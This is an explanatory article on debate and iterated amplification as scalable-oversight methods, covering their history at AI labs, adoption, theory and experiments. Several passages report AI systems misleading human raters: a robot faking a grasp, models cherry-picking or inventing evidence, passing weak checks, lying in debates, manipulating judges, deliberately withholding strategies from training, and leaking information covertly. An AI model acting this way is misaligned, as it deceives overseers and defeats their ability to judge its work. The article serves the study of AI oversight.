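# Debate and iterated amplification at OpenAI and DeepMind, and why they saw little use in production

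## What problem do debate and iterated amplification address, and what would count as adopting them?

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person answer hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and that the model then learn from the answers they produce together. Both papers start from the difficulty that a machine-learning system needs a training signal to improve, and somebody or something has to produce the labels, scores or rewards that mark some outputs as better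 than others.

In their 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by where the training signal can come from. In Go, a program can count the score, so the signal is "algorithmic". No program can score whether a car drives well, but a person can demonstrate good driving or recognise it, so the signal is "human". For tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person cannot take in everything that bears on the decision, and waiting some years to see how the economy did gives feedback too slowly to learn from. They knew of no general method for these "beyond human" tasks, and debate and amplification were two attempts to supply one.

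### Learning from human comparisons

The standard way to get a human signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scaled RLHF up to modern neural networks a year before the debate paper. It used the method to train simulated robots and game-playing agents.

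1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person compares two of them and picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a second network, the reward model, to a large pile of such choices, so that it predicts which answer a person would prefer.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. New answers can go back to the raters, and the loop repeats.

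The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means changing its parameters until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. (In the 2017 experiments the raters compared video clips one or two seconds long, and r was a sum over the moments of the clip.)

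Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than any person could give, so a reward model that imitates the human rater does most of the scoring. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, describes a simulated robot that learned to backflip from about 900 bits of feedback. Giving that feedback took a rater under an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also wrote a scoring rule for the backflip by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

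All of this depends on the rater being able to tell good behavior from bad, and the same announcement describes a case where the rater could not. A robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the rater to be grasping it. The rater approved, the reward model learned to predict that approval, and training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The fix was easy because the researchers knew exactly what the rater was missing. It is much less clear what would help a rater judge a long legal argument or a large program.

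In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same failure in text. They trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave human evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right. But with a reward model made for the task, it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence or make it up.

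Those figures are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward model had never received the story, and that the model in training had usually received so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model for training and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again, the newer model learned little beyond guessing. They repeated only one of the original set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

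So the size of the effect in Wen and colleagues' experiment is not something to rely on. The mechanism survives, though. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems whose developers optimised for feedback from users. Their own repair also fits the point, since a judge without the story has no way to reward accuracy and can only reward an argument for sounding right. (Their runs do not separate the judge's missing text from the model's, so this is a reading of the result and not a demonstration.)

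### Scalable oversight and the two proposals

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving correct feedback to an AI system whose work its supervisor cannot fully judge. The term also covers methods for addressing this problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, attributes the difficulty to human judges' limited skill and time, and lists debate and amplification among the proposed solutions.

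Such methods are hard to test because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, people who struggle to evaluate a task will also struggle to verify that the oversight method got it right. Researchers usually get around this with sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned into a research agenda. They pick a task where experts know the answers, let non-experts supervise a model without the experts' help, and use the expert answers only to grade the result. That paper tested a simple method in which people questioned a language model in conversation, and it worked imperfectly but better than expected on two hard question-answering tasks. In the case people worry about, however, all of humanity would be in the non-experts' position, and nobody would have the right answers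 to check against.

In debate, two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements that defend their own answer and attack the other's, until a judge decides who won. Only the winner is rewarded, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer. The hope is that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can still recognise it once the opponent points it out. This rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they call it an empirical question whether this holds in any particular setting. If it does, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters.

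In iterated amplification, models help a person answer a question instead of arguing against each other. The person splits a question too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly, without the person or the splitting. This step is called distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower process. The improved model becomes the assistant for the next round, so the person can take on somewhat harder questions each round. For this to work, people must be able to break hard questions into easier ones, and errors must not accumulate along the way.

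A chatbot trained by debate or amplification could look to its users like any other chatbot. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can just state its answer without a debate. In amplification, the developer likewise discards the breakdown into subquestions after training. Anyone who wants to know whether a lab uses these methods therefore has to find out how the lab trains its models, which is harder than trying the product.

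### Rewards that a program can check

For some of the most valuable tasks, developers found a way around the human judge. If a program can check the answer, the check can serve as the reward. *Tülu 3*, a set of openly documented language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave this approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Tulu 3* (2024) describes it, the developers kept the RLHF procedure but put a checking function in place of the reward model:

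$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if answer } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training maximises v minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The training set held about 30,000 prompts: school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and instructions that a script can check. The gains were narrow. The smaller of two models rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school mathematics, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The larger model stayed at 93.5% on the same mathematics test. Adding the old reward model's scores to the check mostly added noise.

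Training with verifiable rewards spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, names the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among the systems trained this way and explains that the method spares developers from collecting comparisons or training a reward model. *Chart Specification* (February 2026), a paper on turning charts into code, describes a general shift from human preferences to verifiable rewards for tasks with objective answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual lookup and games as suitable domains.

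The same guide names the remaining weakness, which is that a model can pass the check without being right. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment happens to be an example. They stood in for a hurried human reviewer with a program that ran only the two easiest tests for each problem. After training on that reward, human evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, while the share of correct ones hardly moved. (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll object here as well, since about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.)

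Verifiable rewards are another way to train a model to surpass its supervisors. Even a simple proof checker can correctly reward a proof that no person would have found, and no debate is needed to establish that the proof is sound. Scalable oversight is still needed for work that no program can check and that people check badly, such as research plans, policy recommendations, and code that must meet a customer's needs. There is a lot of such work, but it does not include the mathematics and coding problems on which a lab can most easily measure its progress.

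### Four levels of adoption

Much of the disagreement about whether these methods succeeded comes from using "adoption" to mean different things. This section distinguishes four levels of adoption.

1. **Published experiments.** Researchers test the method and report the results. No released model depends on it.
2. **A tool for review or evaluation.** A developer uses the method to examine outputs, for example by having one model attack another's answer so that staff can spot errors. Nothing from this enters training.
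3. **A component in training.** The method contributes to the training of a released model alongside other sources. Model-written criticism that helps human raters make better comparisons for RLHF would count.
4. **The training signal itself.** The released model learns from the protocol's own output and from nothing else that could replace it. For debate this means that the judges' verdicts are the reward, and for amplification that the model learns from the answers of the assisted person.

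A quick way to tell level 3 from level 4 is to ask what the developer could train on without the method. At level 3 the developer would still have a training signal, though perhaps a worse one, while at level 4 there would be none.

The claim that debate and iterated amplification never reached production concerns only level 4. They could still have seen quite a lot of use at levels 2 and 3, especially through methods that borrow part of either protocol. Level 4 is so demanding that the verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3* would not meet it, because they came after a stage of preference training that would have produced a usable model without them. Falling short of level 4 is therefore weak evidence that a method failed, though being absent from level 3 as well would be much stronger evidence.

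Outsiders can only partly check any of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items, including whether a company reveals all the stages of its training and what the model learns at each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be because the items were substantially revised between the two years, but 40 is low either way. The middle group, which includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36.

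Even former employees have to guess how the labs train their models. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that the labs probably train models against their own critiques as well as on verifiable rewards, but added that this was only a belief.

The absence of debate or amplification from a lab's documents is some evidence, though not proof, that the lab does not use them. A company that had trained a released model by debate would probably say so, even if it kept the details private, because it could advertise this as a safety achievement.

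## Who promoted the two methods inside the labs, and with what authority?

Debate had a committed advocate at OpenAI or DeepMind in every year from 2018 to at least 2025, and iterated amplification had one at OpenAI until 2021. Such advocates are called champions, people inside an organisation who promote an innovation and seek resources and users for it. A champion's achievements depend on what they control. The head of a research team can choose what its members study, but a large experiment also requires a compute budget, and changing a released model requires a say over production training, the training that a developer applies to the models it releases.

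The periods below start from a method's publication or from the advocate's arrival, whichever came later.

| Method and lab | Main advocates | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate at OpenAI | Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano, Beth Barnes | May 2018 to at least April 2021 | about 3 years |
| Debate at DeepMind | Irving, then Rohin Shah, Zachary Kenton and Jonah Brown-Cohen | around the end of 2019 to at least 2025 | 5 years or more |
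| Debate at Anthropic | Sam Bowman, Tamera Lanham, Ansh Radhakrishnan | 2023, perhaps longer | about a year on record |
| Amplification at OpenAI | Christiano | October 2018 to 2021 | 2 to 3 years |
| Amplification at DeepMind | nobody known, though Jan Leike worked on a close relative | late 2018 to early 2021 | about 2 years |

### OpenAI

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI the same year. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he led OpenAI's alignment research (making AI systems do what people want) until 2021. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment, says Christiano eventually ran the team working on aligning language models.

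Irving also arrived in 2017, from Google Brain, and led a group called the Reflection Team. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), the slides for a talk in April 2019, divided the company into three branches: capability, safety and policy. Reflection was one of four subteams in the safety branch. It worked on learning what people want by asking them questions, and was responsible for both debate and amplification. The other subteams studied how to read a network's "thoughts", how to make systems robust, and how networks change as they grow. OpenAI's big engineering projects at the time, a system that played the video game Dota and a robotics project, belonged to the capability branch.

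In 2019 the two methods shared one of four subteams. Irving had some power to hire, and he told 80,000 Hours that he had brought in Barnes to run debate experiments with people. She had previously been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. Filan (2021) introduced her as still at OpenAI in April 2021. OpenAI was also trying to recruit social scientists, because nobody knew how well human judges would do.

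The resulting group was small, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists four main researchers for the second half of 2019: Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. They used people as the debaters, so the work relied more on staff time and paid participants than on computing power. Amplification requires people to split up questions, and much of the testing of whether they can do so took place outside OpenAI. Ought, a research nonprofit with Christiano on its board, ran such tests. Its *Progress Update October 2019* (2019) mentions more than 60 participants, who together put in over 150 hours a week. Ought's tests required nothing from the people who trained OpenAI's largest models.

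Irving left for DeepMind around the end of 2019. He was still presenting OpenAI's work in April of that year, Barnes and colleagues list him on a project that ran until December, and the technology news site UKTN (2024) says he spent two years at OpenAI. OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until June 2020, so it had no commercial model to train with debate while Irving was there.

Christiano and Barnes were still there when that changed. Jeffrey Wu, a research engineer who had worked on training with people in the loop since August 2018, trained the first beta version of OpenAI's "instruct" series, language models that customers could direct with plain instructions. Ouyang, from the four-person debate group, became first author of the 2022 paper that described those models. The paper's method was RLHF. So at least one person who had worked on debate helped shape a released model,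 which makes it hard to blame the outcome at OpenAI entirely on a separation between safety researchers and products.

Dario Amodei, the third author of the debate paper, had more authority than Irving or Christiano. He was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020, and he then co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. He is the only one of the three who has since had clear authority over how a company trains the models it sells.

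But Amodei may never have thought debate was necessary. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the two of them had disagreed on this at OpenAI, in front of a blackboard, in 2018 or 2019. Amodei's view, as Irving remembers it, was that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected a break somewhere around human level, because none of the training data comes from beyond that point. Someone who holds the first view can find debate interesting, and put his name to a paper about it, without wanting to pay much for it. (This is one man's memory of a conversation some seven years earlier, and Amodei might describe it differently.)

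Leike came to OpenAI from DeepMind, where he had co-written the 2017 paper on RLHF and then worked on recursive reward modelling, in which people use models they have already trained to help judge the next model's work. Irving described it as closely related to debate and amplification. Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment work, the year Christiano left. In July 2023 the company made him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, joint heads of a new Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. None of the other champions of these methods is known to have had a stated share of a lab's compute. But the promise covered a broad research programme, and debate was at most one part of it. Leike resigned in May 2024, as the team came to an end.

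### DeepMind

Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team for about four years, until December 2023. In May 2022, DeepMind advertised for machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists and engineers to join the team. According to the notice, a sister team would generate many ideas about alignment, and Irving's team would pick a few of the most promising and make them work on the strongest models available, in close collaboration with the people who pretrained those models. DeepMind gave debate as its example of how to help human supervisors.

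On paper, this was a much better position than the one at OpenAI. Yet in July 2022, four years after the debate paper, Irving said in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), "I still haven't implemented the full system". Long, multi-round debates were still some way off, and he thought most of the major uncertainties remained.

By then the team had built only some of the parts. One project used a language model to write up to a million questions and searched for those that made another model misbehave. Another, GopherCite, trained a model to support its answers with quotations from sources. Irving told Filan that this was relevant to debate because a debate has to end in facts the judge can check, and the facts every judge already knows cover few subjects. If debaters can cite documents, they can argue about many more.

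Irving's idea of debate had also widened. DeepMind wrote in the 2022 notice that the correct interpretation of debate was "agents should critique themselves", and Irving told Filan that he was confident models would come to do this, though less sure about the surrounding protocol. This makes his success in promoting debate harder to judge, because a lab that adopted some form of self-critique would have adopted the idea as he described it in 2022, but in a form very different from the two-player game of 2018.

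Irving's team at DeepMind worked on large models, but for most of his time there the lab did not release its language models to the public. Sparrow, a conversational model he worked on around 2022, remained a research system. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, the month he left. So at both labs, the most persistent advocate of debate had left by the time the lab had an established language-model product.

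DeepMind continued working on debate after Irving left. By 2024 Shah was one of four leaders of a group of roughly 30 to 50 people working on the safety of future, more capable systems. The group described this kind of oversight as one of its three big bets of the previous year and a half. Kenton was first author on the group's main experimental paper on debate that year. Brown-Cohen worked on the theory and published with Irving before and after Irving's departure, most recently in 2025.

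These researchers worked near a separate team, Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for the current Gemini models. Both teams belonged to the same organisation under Anca Dragan, and some projects involved both. A debate researcher at Google DeepMind in 2024 could therefore argue for the method directly to the people in charge of safety training, but could not decide whether they used it. Research there was secure enough that someone could pursue an uncertain idea for years before it proved useful.

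### Anthropic and New York University

At a workshop in December 2023, Bowman presented debate as the main agenda he was pursuing with collaborators at Anthropic and New York University (*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, 2023). He credited Lanham, at Anthropic, with helping turn a loose set of ideas into a written plan.

At the university, Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein ran an experiment with human debaters. They recruited much of the university's competitive debating team, whose members came in for several hours a week over several months. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan led experiments with language models. His group used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to win debates, and fine-tuned another version to act as the judge.

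Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, so Bowman's collaborators could run debate training on one of the company's commercial models within months of its release. Irving never had the chance to do this at OpenAI. But the debaters were copies made for research, and there is no sign that Anthropic used the results of their training in the Claude it offered customers.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic's leadership backed the work. In its autumn 2023 progress update, Anthropic thanked more than 25 people, including Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders; Leike, then at OpenAI; and Irving, then at DeepMind. People are often thanked for minor help, so Kaplan's name is weak evidence of leadership support. The list is better evidence of how small the field was, with the same few people advising each other across three competing companies. It is unclear whether Anthropic kept a group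 on debate after 2023.

### Positions outside the labs

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI systems with human interests. He then joined the US government, where he worked on testing frontier models at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

He returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, from 9 September, reported that he had also joined the company's board, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer there. The Foundation's account is probably correct, since it is more specific and the Foundation made the appointment. He remains an adviser at the government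 centre, but will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluation of models.

The seat formally gives Christiano more power over OpenAI's conduct than he had as a researcher, and it came about five years after he left. A board committee can demand evidence of safety and question the company's precautions, but it does not normally design the reward that a model trains on. He also did not get the seat as an advocate of a particular method. The OpenAI Foundation praised his "foundational work" on RLHF and did not mention debate or amplification.

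Irving joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave as one reason that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI. His new post let him continue working on debate, but not full time. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, he recalled that he had at first spent about 80% of his advisory work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. By the end he gave about 20% to alignment and the rest to advising teams across the institute. The institute's alignment researchers also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme.

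In 2026 Irving, colleagues from the institute, and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded a research organisation called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Its founders include Jacob Pfau, from the institute's alignment team, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. At launch, it planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. Research directors choose their own projects and report to Irving.

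Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, agreed to grant Resolution $160 million six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution can count on $108 million of this, and the rest depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far.

Irving now directs far more money than anyone is known to have set aside for debate inside a lab, though only part of it will go to debate. Resolution lists debate and amplification under scalable oversight, one area in a portfolio that also includes learning theory, game theory and the study of models' personalities. The founders say any of these lines of research could fail. They considered joining an existing lab but decided against it, partly so that they could speak freely if they found only obstacles. The grant will pay for small and medium-sized experiments, but Resolution has ruled out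 large training runs, so a lab would still have to adopt its findings before they could be used to train a released model.

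## How does debate work, and what does its theory promise?

In a debate, two AI systems, which Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge may simply be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts each debater to win more often.

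Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, which then learns by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. The opponent improves at the same pace, so the game never becomes too easy. The two sides are also roughly equal in ability, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

The paper's example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Before the passport came up, the judge would have chosen Bali. Alice's objection would have changed that choice to Alaska, but the judge would not yet have known about the express service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

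If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best of the three. This rule keeps debates short. Each reply has to deal with the previous one, so the debaters follow a single line of argument instead of comparing every aspect of the destinations. For the same reason, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the other side's case. Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur cannot judge the individual moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

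### If lies are hard to refute

Whether debate trains systems to be honest depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss 0. If both debaters are honest, each wins half the time and averages 0.5. If Bob starts lying and Alice exposes him in six debates out of ten, he averages 0.4, and training pushes him back towards honesty. But if the judge believes him in six out of ten, he averages 0.6, and training makes him lie more. Alice may then do better by lying too, in which case debate trains both systems to deceive the person who is supposed to supervise them.

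With these numbers, honesty is still the better strategy for a debater even if the judge is wrong fairly often. However, it has to be the better strategy on each kind of question, not just on average. A debater that can tell which questions the judge tends to get wrong can lie on those and be honest on the rest.

Irving and colleagues admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but then the two could agree on a consistent set of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose them. They also point out that neither debater has to lie. Both can give the true answer, whereas a defence lawyer may have to argue for a guilty client.

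### What a weak judge can decide with help

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. An exponential number, such as 2ⁿ, is about 10³⁰ steps, too many to run in practice. The debaters, unlike H, have unlimited computing power.

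| What the judge hears | Formula for "yes" | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question, q | $H(q)$ | P |
| One statement, x | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A statement and a reply, y | $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2P$ |
| A long debate | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

On its own, the judge can decide problems in P, those a program can solve in polynomial time. With one statement from a helper, it can decide problems in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a very large sudoku. The paper links NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model finds something its supervisor could not have found but can recognise as good.

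The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the third formula is true if Alice has a statement that wins against every possible reply from Bob. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes P and NP, and computer scientists generally believe that it is far larger. It also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

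The proof uses the known result that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form of the last formula, with "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀) alternating. A debate is that formula played as a game, in which Alice chooses the value at each ∃ and Bob chooses it at each ∀. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, provided the checker can question it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why debate still needs a second debater. Shamir's method requires a mathematically exact definition of the task, which human judgement lacks. A developer can ask people what they think of an output, but has no source code for how they decide. Shamir's theorem no longer holds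 when a computation depends on such a "black box", but two competing provers can still make efficient checking possible.

### Finding one false claim among 1,024

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. A small version of their example shows how debate saves the judge work. There are 172 primes among the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Suppose Alice says there are 173. A judge working alone would have to test all 1,024 numbers to be sure she was wrong.

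In a debate, Alice has to split her total number of primes between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says 97 and 76, which add up to 173. The true total is 172, so at least one number is wrong. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75 primes, so he challenges the 76. Alice then has to split that number in the same way, and so on.

| Bob's challenge | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
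|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 896–1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 960–1,023 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 992–1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 992–1,007 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,000–1,003 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000–1,001 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten choices, Alice is left claiming that 1,001 is prime. It is 7 × 11 × 13, so Bob wins. The judge has checked ten additions and tested one number. If Alice had said 172 and split it correctly each time, Bob could not have won, because her count for whichever half he challenged would have been right.

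Doubling the range adds only one more choice, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that similar savings extend to every problem that debate can decide efficiently. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits, however much computation the answer took. They also proved that no judge can do much better if every bit of the input can affect the answer.

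Debate reduces only the judge's work, however. Bob has to count the primes himself to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. If he picked halves at random, he would find her one false claim in only 1 out of 1,024 debates. For numbers up to 200 bits long, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no real debater could finish. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power.

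*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers as the 2023 paper, calls that assumption too strong. Without it, a dishonest debater may be able to make an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find. Later protocols drop the assumption but cover fewer problems. In the newest, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, provided that small errors in the supporting claims would not overturn the main one.

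### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and could show only pixels that were part of the digit.

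The researchers first trained the judge to recognise digits from random pixels. The table below compares its accuracy on random pixels with the honest debater's win rate, averaged over games where the honest debater went first and games where its opponent did.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
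| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The paper's headline result, in the last column, is not directly comparable with the random-pixel test. When the liar has to commit to an answer, the judge only decides which of two digits fits better, while in the random-pixel test it chooses among ten. The middle column is a fairer comparison because the judge again chooses among all ten, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. By that measure, debate improved accuracy by 15 percentage points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and the honest debater going first, the honest debater won 51.0% of games, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

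(The commitment rule does belong to the protocol, since debaters state their answers before they argue. The liar was also free to choose whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.)

The lies that worked were mostly about eights and nines, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this came from the ban on revealing black pixels, because an honest debater could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 would be white. So the kind of evidence the rules allow can determine which lies succeed.

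The experiment provides little evidence about debates in language, where almost any sentence might be false, because a pixel can only be misleading. The researchers could also train their judge on images with known labels, which a supervisor lacks on the tasks that debate is for. The debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge as they did so. The results therefore show that honesty had an advantage in this game when both sides played well, but not whether training would produce players that good.

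OpenAI also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The human debaters could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal only one pixel. In informal games the honest player usually won. Inventing a detailed lie took so much effort that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. Researchers have since moved on to language models, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

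### What the theory takes for granted

The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect human judges' random mistakes to cancel out over the course of training, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them. For example, people tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges per debate or giving more weight to the better ones. They also worry that a debate might run to 100 statements when a person can keep only three in mind at once. The theorem still holds for a judge who sees only a few statements at a time, but people may not judge well that way.

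A judge also has to be able to check the reasons for an answer piece by piece. This is easy for a count of primes and much harder for a conclusion that rests on a lot of weak evidence. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, which comes from long experience and may be hard to defend step by step. In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues, a reader argued that if debates have to be short, training would favour fast programs over well-designed ones, because speed is much easier to argue about than design quality. Irving accepted that debate favours answers that a short argument can settle, but said one could also call this a preference for answers "that we can be confident of".

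Besides having unlimited computing power, the debaters must be evenly matched and know the same things. Another reader pointed out that Alice could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and Bob would have no time to repeat it. Using one model for both sides helps somewhat, but Christiano still expected a model to be better at arguing some positions than others. The paper suggests letting each debater see the other's internal computations. Bob would then know when Alice was lying, though he would still have to convince the judge.

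Christiano also expressed more doubt than the paper does about whether debate would work if debaters manipulate the judge psychologically. The paper's defence is to keep statements short and rely on the opponent to warn the judge. Christiano thought short statements would help but not solve the problem.

Finally, the theorem describes perfect play, and no training method guarantees it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could arise in self-play, in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and the first to start lying again then wins. In their 2025 safety case, Buhl and colleagues add that a model might deliberately avoid trying certain good strategies, so that training never reinforces them. They did not know how to rule this out, and called it a major gap in their argument that debate could make a system safe.

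Even if all these conditions held, the theory would guarantee only that the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true things to say and how to present them. In the protocol it analyses, Alice reports a long series of probabilities and can alter each one slightly without losing. Over many rounds, these small changes can convey a good deal about a question she was not asked.

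### The extra cost compared with RLHF

Debate adds statements to the two answers that a rater compares in RLHF. The model has to write these statements and the judge has to read them. As an illustration, two answers of 200 words each and six statements of 100 words each would come to 1,000 words per verdict, instead of 400 for the answers alone. An agent that acts step by step needs a separate debate for every action.

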